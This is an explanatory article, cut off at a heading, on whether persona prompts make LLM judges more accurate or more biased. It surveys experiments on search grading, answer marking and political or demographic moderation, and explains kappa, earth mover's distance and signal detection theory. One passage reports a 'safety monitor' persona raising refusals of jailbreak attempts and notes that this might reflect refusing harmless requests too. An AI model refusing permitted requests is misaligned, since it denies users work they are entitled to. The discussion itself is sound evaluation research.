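# Does assigning personas to language model evaluators improve or distort their judgments?

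## What is a persona-prompted judge, and what would make its judgment right?

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, ranks or labels text in place of a human rater. Its prompt contains the text, a question about the text and the permitted answers. The model returns a grade, a label or a preference between two texts, sometimes with reasons. Many prompts also include a persona, which is an instruction to judge as a particular kind of person, such as an expert, a strict academic reviewer, a conservative or a 60-year-old Black woman. A persona takes only a line or two to add, and people add one hoping for judgments that are more accurate or more representative. Testing whether it helps requires first deciding what a right judgment would be, which is hard for many of the tasks where a persona is most tempting.

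### Where LLM judges work

A judge model's most familiar job is testing other models. A benchmark of open-ended questions produces thousands of answers that no simple program can mark, so a judge marks them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes this kind of automated grading as "increasingly central" to how organisations measure AI. The network also advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

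Judges can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, as *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes. The model in training writes an answer, the judge scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so any bias in the judge can pass into the model. In moderation, the judge decides which texts to let through, usually by comparing a rating with a cutoff chosen as a matter of policy. In search, it grades how well a document answers a query, and engineers use the grades to rank search systems.

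According to the checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), researchers should state whether their judge evaluated other models' output or annotated text that no model had generated. This distinction matters for the evidence on personas because some of the most detailed experiments with demographic personas use Reddit comments and workplace emails. Applying their results to a judge that grades chatbot answers is an inference.

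### How a persona enters the prompt

Shortened and slightly reworded, a prompt for rating offensiveness looks like this:

> How offensive do you find this Reddit comment? [text of the comment] Answer with one letter, from A (not offensive at all) to E (very offensive).

And with a persona:

> You are 35 to 39 years old. How offensive do you find this Reddit comment? [text of the comment] Answer with one letter, from A (not offensive at all) to E (very offensive).

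The first version, given to the same model, is the no-persona baseline. Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison for search results in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*. They put "You are acting as {persona}" in front of UMBRELA, a standard prompt for grading relevance, and left everything else alone, so any change in the grades comes from the added words.

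But the added words may have done so merely by being there, because models react to small changes of wording. To check for this, *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) tested placebo prompts alongside its demographic ones. The placebo prompts gave the model a height, a zodiac sign, a house number, something it enjoyed and a favourite colour, none of which should affect how it rates an email's politeness. An effect of race or age means little unless it is clearly larger than the effect of these details. The study also used two baselines, one with no description of the rater and one describing a person of "any gender, any race, any age". Comparisons with a single baseline and no placebo are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

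### What people want from a persona

A role persona names a job, an expertise or an attitude. People who assign a job or an expertise hope the model will use the relevant knowledge and apply the standards of that field. Mohtadi and colleagues sorted their 140 search queries into nine domains, from health to the arts, and gave the judge a description of an expert in the query's domain. They also tried deliberate mismatches, such as a nightclub interior designer for a query on whether teachers should notify parents about state testing. They wanted to find out how much the grades, and the ranking of search systems based on them, would change with the judge's persona.

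Users usually assign an attitude, such as "strict" or "lenient", to set how severely the judge marks or to correct for a judge they think is too generous. Such a persona can be hard to tell apart from a marking instruction. One role in the search experiment, for example, is an assessor who favours verifiable content and penalises speculation even when the document is on topic, which amounts to a rubric presented as a person. If such a persona improves the grades, the improvement may come from the criterion, and the same criterion might have worked as well without the persona.

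A political persona gives the judge a party or an outlook. A moderation team might use two opposing personas to learn whether both sides would consider a rule fair, or to keep one outlook from dominating a set of labels.

Demographic personas specify social attributes such as gender, age, race or education, usually to represent the views of different groups. Running a model many times without a persona does not reproduce the variation found among people. Schäfer and colleagues give the example of a message addressed to a "bro", which an elderly woman might find offensive and a teenage boy acceptable. A single label would leave out one of these views. If a persona could recover the missing view, researchers could use it to approximate the views of groups that are expensive to recruit or missing from the usual pool of raters.

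The last kind describes one individual. A survey by You and colleagues covers systems that store a user's past preferences and feed them back to the judge, and others, such as SynthesizeMe, that condense the history into a lasting profile. The judge has to match only one person, but it needs data about that person, which a demographic label does not require.

### Two standards of rightness

A social media company that wants to apply its content policy and a sociologist who wants to know what offends people can show the same post to the same rater, but they need different things from the answer. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen et al., 2021) calls the company's approach prescriptive. Its guidelines contain one belief, which raters are meant to apply whatever they think themselves. The sociologist's approach is descriptive, a very detailed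 survey of what raters believe.

They showed the difference with human raters. Sixty people, in three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group was asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second was asked whether it met the criteria for hate speech, and was given detailed guidelines. The third was asked the same question as the second, but was given only a short definition. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for many raters (0 is what chance would give, 1 is perfect), was 0.20 in the first group, 0.78 in the second and 0.15 in the third. So people converged when they had detailed criteria, and otherwise fell back on their own views, even when the question mentioned criteria.

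The standard for a persona-prompted judgment depends on whether the task has a reference answer, such as a policy that covers the post, a solution to a maths problem, or a grade from a trained assessor. If it does, the standard is accuracy, and the right judgment is the same whichever persona the judge is given. A moderation judge prompted to be a woman of 60 should still reach the verdict the policy requires, and any change from its baseline verdict either corrects an error or introduces one. Where people legitimately disagree, no single label is correct, and the standard is fidelity, meaning how closely the judge's ratings match those of the real people the persona names. A persona that changes nothing may be ideal when the standard is accuracy, but it fails on fidelity wherever the named group differs from the judge's default.

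A persona can improve a judge's decisions by one of these standards and worsen them by the other. Suppose a persona makes a judge flag more comments as hateful, just as members of the named group would. The judge now estimates the group's view more accurately, but if its task is to apply a policy that permits those comments, the added flags are false positives.

Real tasks do not always fit these categories cleanly. Search relevance has official grades, but Mohtadi and colleagues cite decades of research in which qualified assessors disagreed about relevance, though the resulting ranking of search systems often stayed much the same. Even one careful rater may find two answers reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that forcing the rater to choose "yes" or "no" hides this, and that people and models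 may choose differently in such cases. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the judge chosen by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen after allowing for more than one reasonable answer.

The human ratings used as a reference can also be poor. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers validate judges on SummEval, a widely used collection of human ratings of summaries. The original raters scored five summaries side by side on a scale of 1 to 5. Later papers had models score summaries singly or in pairs, on scales that ranged from 1–3 to 1–100, and with definitions of "fluency" that differed from the original and from each other. Because the people and the models were answering different questions, high agreement between them is hard to interpret, and so is any increase in agreement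 from adding a persona.

### Weighted kappa, for tasks with a reference

The simplest measure of accuracy is the share of items on which the judge and the reference agree, but it can make a poor judge look accurate when one label is much more common than the others. If the reference marks 80 of 100 documents as irrelevant, a judge that always answers "irrelevant" reaches 80% agreement without distinguishing relevant documents from irrelevant ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label, and this judge's kappa is 0.

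Grades on an ordered scale raise a further issue: confusing "relevant" with "highly relevant" is a smaller mistake than confusing "highly relevant" with "irrelevant". Weighted kappa charges more for the larger mistake. In the quadratic form that *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) sets out for automated scoring,

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(K-1)^2}$$

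Here $K$ is the number of grades, $O_{ij}$ is the share of items to which the first rater gave grade $i$ and the second grade $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if each rater had kept their overall grade frequencies but rated independently of the other. On a five-point scale, a disagreement of one grade has weight 1/16, two grades 1/4, and the full length of the scale 1. The measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and it can be negative.

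A sensible standard for a judge is how well people agree with each other, since no single threshold applies everywhere. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares each judge's kappa with the ten kappas between pairs of five human experts. If experts reach only 0.6 with each other, a judge at 0.6 is doing about as well as another expert would.

If kappa falls after a persona is added, the judge may have become worse at telling good documents from bad. Or it may only have become stricter on all documents, a threshold shift that leaves its ranking of them mostly unchanged.

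### Similarity of distributions, for tasks without one

Kappa compares single labels, which don't record how raters split on an item. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, therefore compare whole distributions. For the human distribution, they count how many members of a group chose each point on a five-point scale. For the model's distribution, they take the probability the model gives each of the five answer letters and rescale these probabilities to sum to 1. This treats the model's uncertainty as a forecast of human disagreement, so a probability of 0.52 on answer D predicts that 52% of the group would choose D. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* found that demographic personas bring judges closer to some groups and take them further from others.

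They measure the gap with the earth mover's distance (EMD). Picture each distribution as earth heaped on five spots in a row. The distance is the least work that turns one set of heaps into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the number of steps it travels. On an ordered scale one can compute it by going up the scale and adding the differences between the running totals:

$$\mathrm{EMD}(p,q) = \sum_{m=1}^{K-1}\left|\sum_{j\le m}p_j - \sum_{j\le m}q_j\right|$$

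The largest possible value is $K-1$, when all of one distribution sits at the bottom of the scale and all of the other at the top. Dividing by it and subtracting from 1 gives the similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect match:

$$s(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{EMD}(p,q)}{K-1}$$

The conditioning effect is the change in $s$ when the persona goes in. With $q_g$ for the real ratings of group $g$, $p_g$ for the judge's distribution under that group's persona and $p_\emptyset$ for its distribution without one,

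$$\Delta s = s(p_g, q_g) - s(p_\emptyset, q_g)$$

A positive $\Delta s$ means the persona moved the judge towards the group it names, and a negative $\Delta s$ means it moved the judge away from that group.

One of their examples is a Reddit comment that swears, hopes the courts will strike down certain laws, and attacks old politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was. Llama 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, also rated it without a persona, as a man, and as a woman. To calculate the mean rating, the five possible answers are scored as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

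| Ratings | A (not offensive) | B | C | D | E (very offensive) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Four women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Llama 70B, no persona | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| Llama 70B as a man | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Llama 70B as a woman | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

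The men and the women have the same mean, but their answers are spread differently, which comparing means alone would miss. The men's answers cluster around mild offence, while half the women saw no offence and one found the comment very offensive. The running totals over the first four answers are 0, 0.5, 1, 1 for the men and 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 for the women. The differences are 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to an EMD of 1, so $s$ = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

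The same sum for each version of the judge gives:

| Judge | EMD to the men | s | EMD to the women | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.97 | 0.76 | 1.45 | 0.64 |
| As a man | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| As a woman | 1.32 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 0.67 |

For the men, the persona cuts the distance from 0.97 to 0.35, so $\Delta s$ is 0.62/4, or about +0.15. For the women, the distance falls from 1.45 to 1.30, so $\Delta s$ is about +0.04. Both personas help by this measure.

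The second gain, however, came from an overcorrection. Without a persona, the judge was much harsher than the women. With the woman persona, it became much milder than they were, putting 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", which was only slightly closer to their ratings. The man persona matches the women's ratings better than the woman persona does (0.80 against 0.67). A positive $\Delta s$ can therefore come from moving the judge away from a bad default, even if the persona doesn't capture what distinguishes the group.

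The score also rewards hedging. A judge that put 0.2 on every answer without reading the comment would score 0.85 against these four women, higher than any version of Llama in the table. Occhipinti and colleagues guard against this with a second measure, which gives credit only when the judge's most probable answer is also the group's most common one. With four raters to a group, each person is a quarter of the distribution, so the result for a single comment is weak evidence about men or women in general. The paper's conclusions rest on averages over 7,210 texts and 43,402 ratings from 971 people.

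## Do expert, strict or lenient personas make a judge more accurate?

Microsoft ran one of the first controlled tests of a role persona while looking for a cheaper way to grade results for its search engine, Bing. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, took 3,000 pairs of a query and a document from a 2004 test collection. Trained assessors had already graded these pairs, and a version of GPT-4 now graded them again. The prompt had five optional parts, and the researchers tried all 32 combinations. One part was a role persona, "you are a search quality rater evaluating the relevance of web pages". Averaged over the combinations, each part changed the judge's kappa with the assessors as follows:

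| Part added to the prompt | Average change in kappa |
|---|---|
| Role persona | −0.04 |
| Short description of what the query means | +0.01 |
| Longer note on which documents should count | +0.06 |
| Separate scores for topicality and trustworthiness before the overall grade | +0.21 |
| Instruction to simulate several raters | −0.13 |

The "search quality rater" role lowered kappa in 15 of the 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they included it. The researchers had expected the role to help because Google's published guidelines for its raters use the same phrase, which they hoped would lead the model to apply the standards in those guidelines.

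A change of 0.04 is small compared with the effect of wording. When Thomas and colleagues paraphrased the instructions of their best prompt in 42 ways, kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, with no obvious difference between the good versions and the bad ones. A gain of a few hundredths on a single wording is therefore weak evidence that a persona helps. The 16 comparisons are better evidence, although they all use the same model and the same persona sentence.

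Asking for separate scores helped about five times as much as the role hurt. The researchers suspect that the gain came from working in steps rather than from the particular aspects they chose. Asking the judge for a trustworthiness score worked better here than naming a person who would care about trustworthiness. The simulated raters did worst, but the model wrote their scores one after another in a single reply, so they were not independent in the way that separately prompted judges could be.

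### Matching the expert to the question

"Search quality rater" is a generic role, and a specialist might do better. Mohtadi and colleagues tested this in their experiment on grading search results. They used five roles:

- a query-aligned assessor, whose background is close to the query, such as a single parent campaigning for education reform for the query about state testing;
- an expert in the query's domain;
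- an "orthogonal" assessor, chosen because its background has little to do with the query;
- an evidence checker, who penalises unsupported claims;
- a professional search quality rater, much like the role in the Microsoft test.

The evidence checker and the search rater had fixed descriptions. For the other roles, the researchers picked a persona for each query by measuring how similar its description was to the query or its domain. They did this once with PersonaHub, a collection of short synthetic descriptions of people, and once with a collection from the chipmaker NVIDIA, from which they used lists of professional skills but left out demographic and lifestyle details. This gave eight personas in all.

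Six models judged two test collections. DL20 has 54 queries, mostly short and factual, and RAG24 has 86 longer and more open-ended ones. To save money, the judges read a summary of about 80 tokens instead of each full document. The comparison between personas was still fair, but the summaries may have left out details that an expert would have noticed.

For each query, the researchers calculated the judge's weighted kappa with the human grades and subtracted the same model's kappa without a persona. The averages for three of the models show how much the answer depends on the judge:

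| Judge | Collection | Expert (PersonaHub) | Expert (skills) | Unrelated (PersonaHub) | Unrelated (skills) | Evidence checker | Search rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | DL20 | +0.018 | +0.010 | +0.021 | +0.039 | +0.006 | −0.024 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | RAG24 | 0.000 | −0.007 | 0.000 | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.003 |
| GPT-4o | DL20 | −0.045 | −0.043 | −0.056 | −0.049 | −0.080 | −0.074 |
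| GPT-4o | RAG24 | −0.072 | −0.091 | −0.081 | −0.095 | −0.116 | −0.090 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DL20 | −0.136 | −0.163 | −0.123 | −0.140 | −0.102 | −0.148 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RAG24 | −0.048 | −0.073 | −0.056 | −0.061 | −0.047 | −0.079 |

The strongest evidence for personas comes from Qwen-2.5-72B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, but even its results give little support for expertise. Its largest gain came from a list of skills unrelated to the query, so the expert's knowledge does not explain the improvement. On RAG24, where one might expect expertise to matter more, no persona helped the model on average.

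GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B agreed less with the human graders under all eight personas on both collections. Model size does not explain the pattern, since agreement for GPT-4o-mini, the smaller version of GPT-4o, never changed by more than 0.013 in either direction.

The researchers also counted the queries on which each persona raised kappa. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the unrelated skills raised it on 74% of the DL20 queries. For GPT-4o, no persona raised it on more than 37% of queries in either collection, and for Llama-3.1-8B, the search rater raised it on none of the DL20 queries. These figures slightly understate the personas' benefit because a query on which the persona changes nothing counts as a failure, which puts the neutral point below 50%.

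Results are also mixed when a model with an expert persona answers questions itself. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Most often, the persona made no significant difference. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, it left accuracy unchanged or improved it on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points with each step in the expert's specialisation, from "math" to something like "properties of the ceiling function".

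Irrelevant details had larger effects. The researchers told the models that their name was Gustavo or that their favourite colour was green, and for each task they compared the worst of these personas with the baseline. Accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the most extreme case. Larger models were no more robust. Telling models to ignore irrelevant attributes helped only the largest ones, with 70 billion parameters or more. A small gain from an "expert in biology" persona therefore needs checking against a persona with an irrelevant detail as well as the baseline.

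Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a clearer loss. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that the persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts, though they did not test this directly. On MT-Bench, where an LLM judge scores answers to open-ended questions, long personas raised scores for extracting information and for science questions but lowered them for coding and the humanities. A "safety monitor" persona raised the share of jailbreak attempts that the model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%.

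*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) also found that expert personas did not reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic questions. Expert personas from the wrong field sometimes lowered accuracy, and personas with little knowledge, such as a layperson or a toddler, often did. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* points out that many users assign roles anyway, partly because guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often recommends it.

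How much these results apply to judging depends on what the judge has to know. A judge checking a factual answer without a reference must work out whether the answer is true, which is much like answering an MMLU question, so a persona that impairs recall could make its verdicts worse. If the prompt includes a reference solution, the judge mostly has to compare two texts, so the persona should do less harm. The MT-Bench gains are the least relevant to judging, because they reflect another model's preference for the answers, often for their structure and tone, and a judge usually returns only a label or a number.

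### Strict and lenient judges

A persona can change a judge's verdicts even when the prompt includes a reference answer. In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small models marked answers that two other models had given to questions in maths, science and general reasoning. The judge saw the question, the reference answer and the other model's answer, and decided whether that answer was correct. Each condition covered 64,824 verdicts, so differences of half a point are well beyond sampling noise.

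Five of the judges repeated the task under six personas. The strict persona was a "highly critical academic reviewer" told to lower the score when uncertain. The lenient one was a supportive teacher, told to give partial credit and overlook minor errors. The remaining four were an industry professional, a logic-focused evaluator, a safety auditor looking for invented facts, and a judge of helpfulness. The judges gave either a one-word verdict or a verdict after written reasoning. Accuracy, in per cent, for four of them:

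| Judge | Reply | No persona | Strict | Lenient | Other four personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One word | 86.8 | 86.7 | 76.6 | 85.4–87.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning | 83.7 | 78.3 | 81.3 | 81.6–84.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | One word | 88.2 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 86.7–87.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | Reasoning | 87.6 | 75.7 | 86.5 | 83.6–87.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | One word | 87.6 | 89.0 | 89.7 | 88.4–89.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | One word | 89.5 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 89.3–89.4 |
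| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning | 87.9 | 87.8 | 88.0 | 87.8–88.2 |

The lenient persona lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 10.2 points, and Laddha and colleagues found that the judge had begun to accept wrong answers that came with plausible reasoning. Their data allow a rough estimate of how many more it accepted. When the two student models' scores are weighted by benchmark size, about 68% of the answers were correct and 32% were wrong. Leniency should not make a judge reject more correct answers, so the entire loss must come from the wrong ones. A loss of 10.2 points is about a third of that 32%, so the persona raised the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by at least 32 percentage points.

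The judge may simply have been following the lenient persona's instructions, which required it to disregard the task. Under the main prompt, the judge must give one of two verdicts and look only at the final answer. The persona adds instructions to give partial credit, which that format doesn't allow, and to pay attention to the core idea.

Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, had the opposite problem. When it reasoned before answering, the strict persona led it to reject correct answers, and its accuracy fell by 11.9 points. When it replied with one word, the same persona lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. The researchers think that written reasoning lets the persona influence the verdict more.

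Qwen3-14B's accuracy barely changed under any persona. With one-word verdicts, the largest change from the baseline was 0.2 points. Laddha and colleagues see this as a sign that the model has a stable idea of correctness. But the task requires little discretion, and personas might affect the model more when it marks essays. Some changes could also be missing from the accuracy figures, because a persona that corrects 500 verdicts and spoils another 500 leaves the total unchanged.

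When a judge improves under a persona, the persona itself may not be the cause. All six personas improved Qwen3-4B's one-word verdicts, including the strict and the lenient one. If the judge had been too severe or too generous, one of those two should have made it worse. More likely, any system message would have helped, since the baseline had none. A placebo persona would have tested that.

### Better judgment or a different threshold?

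Under the lenient and strict personas, the judges may have shifted their threshold for marking an answer correct or become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory measures these two effects separately.

The theory treats the judge as if it gave each answer a hidden score for how correct it looks and accepted every answer above a threshold. Correct answers score higher on average, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold produces some mistakes. Let the hit rate $H$ be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate $F$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

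$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.8)=0.84$. The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the average scores of the two groups. It is 0 for a judge that cannot tell them apart. The criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold. It is 0 halfway between the groups, negative for a lenient judge and positive for a strict one.

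Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and a lenient persona raises these figures to 93% and 42%.

| | No persona | Lenient persona |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted ($H$) | 80% | 93% |
| Wrong answers accepted ($F$) | 20% | 42% |
| Sensitivity $d'$ | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Criterion $c$ | 0 | −0.64 |
| Accuracy when 50% of answers are correct | 80% | 75.5% |
| Accuracy when 80% of answers are correct | 80% | 86% |

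The lenient persona has not changed the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so whether it appears to improve accuracy depends entirely on the share of correct answers in the test set. When half the answers are correct, the lenient judge's accuracy is (93 + 58)/2 = 75.5%, and a researcher would conclude that leniency does harm. When 80% are correct, its accuracy is 0.8 × 93 + 0.2 × 58 = 86%, and the same persona looks like an improvement. The judge is equally accurate with and without the persona when about 63% of answers are correct.

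Kappa corrects for chance but does not solve the problem. In this example, it falls from 0.60 to 0.51 on the balanced set and rises from 0.49 to 0.54 on the other.

For a given share $p$ of correct answers, the best threshold is

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{\text{cost of accepting a wrong answer}}{\text{cost of rejecting a correct one}}\right)$$

If the two kinds of error are equally bad and 80% of answers are correct, this gives a best threshold of −0.82. The lenient persona came fairly close to it by chance, and the best threshold would have gained only another 0.3 points. But if accepting a wrong answer were four times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the best threshold would be 0, where the judge started. A persona is a clumsy way to adjust the threshold. If the judge returns a numerical score, its user can set the cutoff directly, using a sample of human-labelled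 items, and move it when the mix of answers changes.

Real judges show threshold shifts too. Thomas and colleagues reported both kappa and the AUC, which is the chance that the judge scores a relevant document above an irrelevant one and doesn't depend on a cutoff. When they added the role persona to a prompt that already had the query description, the separate scores and the simulated raters, kappa fell from 0.42 to 0.34, while the AUC stayed at 0.80. The role changed where the grades fell relative to the cutoff, but the judge ordered the documents about as well as before. In the barest prompt, the role lowered kappa from 0.38 to 0.32 and the AUC from 0.73 to 0.71, so there it probably also made the judge slightly worse at telling relevant documents from irrelevant ones.

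In search evaluation, a uniform shift in grades matters less than the drop in kappa suggests, because the grades are mainly used to rank search systems. Mohtadi and colleagues compared each judge's ranking with the human ranking using Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order.

| Judge | Collection | Tau without persona | Tau across the eight personas |
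|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | DL20 | 0.94 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | RAG24 | 0.90 | 0.89–0.95 |
| GPT-4o | DL20 | 0.94 | 0.87–0.95 |
| GPT-4o | RAG24 | 0.90 | 0.86–0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DL20 | 0.90 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RAG24 | 0.85 | 0.74–0.82 |

Personas lowered GPT-4o's agreement with human grades on individual documents but usually had little effect on how it ranked search systems. On RAG24, the unrelated PersonaHub persona lowered kappa by 0.081, yet the ranking moved closer to the human one, with tau rising from 0.90 to 0.94. Several personas also lowered search systems' scores across the board under GPT-4o's grades, which is more consistent with stricter grading than with confused grading. This evidence is indirect because a ranking averages over many queries and some errors cancel.

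Personas did more than shift Llama-3.1-8B's judgments uniformly, because they also changed how it ranked systems. With the evidence-checker persona on DL20, it put about 81% of system pairs in the same order as human judges did, compared with 95% without a persona. On that collection, its personas moved a system by five places on average, and in one case by 32. Even with GPT-4o, one system moved by 17 places on RAG24, so the developer of a particular system has more reason to worry about the judge's persona than someone comparing all the systems.

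For the Llama judge in SLMJURY, accuracy alone cannot show whether a persona changed the judge's threshold or its ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Laddha and colleagues describe the lenient persona as lowering the threshold for correctness, but also as replacing the question "is the answer correct?" with "is the reasoning attempt reasonable?". A lower threshold would not change $d'$, but answering a different question would reduce it, and no choice of cutoff would restore it. The hit rate and false-alarm rate for each persona would show which happened. Similarly, more refusals of jailbreak attempts by the safety monitor in the study by Hu and colleagues might reflect better recognition of attacks or a greater tendency to refuse any request, and only the refusal rate on harmless requests can distinguish the two.

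### Choosing the best of 1,500 personas

The judges in these experiments are small or date from 2024 or earlier. A test at Netflix gives some reason to think that personas still matter in stronger models, though Qwen3-14B's steadiness might suggest that they matter less as models improve. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used a commercial model that they describe as state-of-the-art but do not name. The model checked queries and responses in a recommendation service against the company's guidelines, for instance on sensitive content. For each of 1,500 personas from a public role-play dataset, it wrote brief reasoning in character and answered "yes" or "no". The researchers compared its answers with human labels.

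They measured performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". F1 combines precision (the share of items given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of items deserving a label that get it). On one task about sensitive content, macro-F1 ranged from 0.416 with the worst persona to 0.792 with the best. On a harder task, checking whether a recommended title answers the user's query, it ranged from roughly 0.33 to 0.65.

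Dong and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like error is a mismatch in reasoning style, which choosing a suitable persona for each task could correct. But on the harder task, most personas scored around 0.45, while the same model scored 0.513 without one. The study had two sensitive-content tasks, and it is unclear which one the personas judged. Without a persona, the model scored 0.901 on one and 0.622 on the other, so the best of 1,500 personas scored either well above the plain prompt or well below it. All these comparisons are rough, because the scores without a persona come from the full test sets and the persona scores come from a subset.

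The best score is also likely to overstate that persona's accuracy. If 1,500 personas each gave the right verdict 70% of the time and their errors were independent, then on a test of 200 items the best would score about 80% and the worst about 59% by chance alone. On new items, the top scorer would average 70%. With 5,000 test items, the range would shrink to about 68–72%. Personas of the same model share many of their errors, which also narrows the range. Chance may therefore explain only part of the spread at Netflix, but choosing the persona with the top score still selects for luck as well as quality.

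The remedy is to choose the persona on one set of labelled items and measure it on another. Dong and colleagues report no such test of their best persona. Thomas and colleagues ran one for their prompts. They split their 3,000 graded documents in half at random, picked the best of 42 paraphrases on one half, and compared it with the original wording on the other. The chosen paraphrase won in 989 of 1,000 random splits. Selection worked because they had few candidates and 1,500 documents to compare them on. However, both halves drew on the same 250 search topics, so the result is weaker evidence of how the chosen wording would do on new topics. A persona meant for next month's posts needs to be tested against the plain prompt on posts written after the ones used to choose it.

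## What political and social biases can a persona bring into a judgment?

Tests of a persona usually compare the judge's average accuracy across all items with and without the persona. A persona can leave that average almost unchanged while making the judge stricter about attacks on one group and more tolerant of attacks on another. In content moderation, this shift can matter more than a point or two of accuracy because it determines which users the rules protect.

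### Sorting personas by their politics

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested six open-weight models for this kind of bias in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*. Three were text-only and three could also read images. They first had the models answer the Political Compass Test under each of 200,000 personas from PersonaHub. The test uses 62 statements to place a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

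For each model, the researchers then picked 400 personas with extreme positions, 100 from each corner of the compass, and a second set from the far left and far right of the economic axis. The model classified the same posts or memes as harmful or harmless under every chosen persona. A persona counts as left-wing here because the model gave left-wing answers under it, which doesn't mean that the model judges posts under that persona as left-wing people would.

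Personas hardly changed accuracy on 10,000 posts, some of them hateful towards groups such as women, Muslims or Jews. Averaged over the four corners, accuracy rose from 77.4% without a persona to 78.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 78.0% to 78.3% for Llama-3.1-70B, and from 80.8% to 81.3% for Qwen2.5-32B. Accuracy on memes also changed little for two of the three image models. For the third, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it fell from 63.8% to 57.3%, and with personas the model flagged only 3–6% of the memes as hateful.

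The personas did differ in how much they flagged. As an authoritarian right-winger, Llama-3.1-70B flagged 31.5% of the posts, and as a libertarian left-winger 36.7%. The libertarian-left personas flagged the most in five of the six models. From the precision and recall that Civelli and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-70B, one can work out roughly what happened to the 10,000 posts:

| Persona | Hateful posts flagged (of about 2,180) | Harmless posts flagged (of about 7,820) | Accuracy |
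|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian right | 1,610 | 1,540 | 78.9% |
| Libertarian left | 1,820 | 1,850 | 77.9% |

The libertarian-left personas caught about 210 more hateful posts but wrongly flagged about 310 more harmless ones. That is a net increase of about 100 errors, which lowered accuracy by one point. The personas mostly changed the threshold for flagging a post, which became lower (the criterion $c$ fell from about 0.1 to −0.1). They were also slightly better at telling hateful posts from harmless ones (sensitivity $d'$ rose from about 1.5 to 1.7). Their accuracy fell only because most of the posts were harmless.

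### Do personas with the same politics agree?

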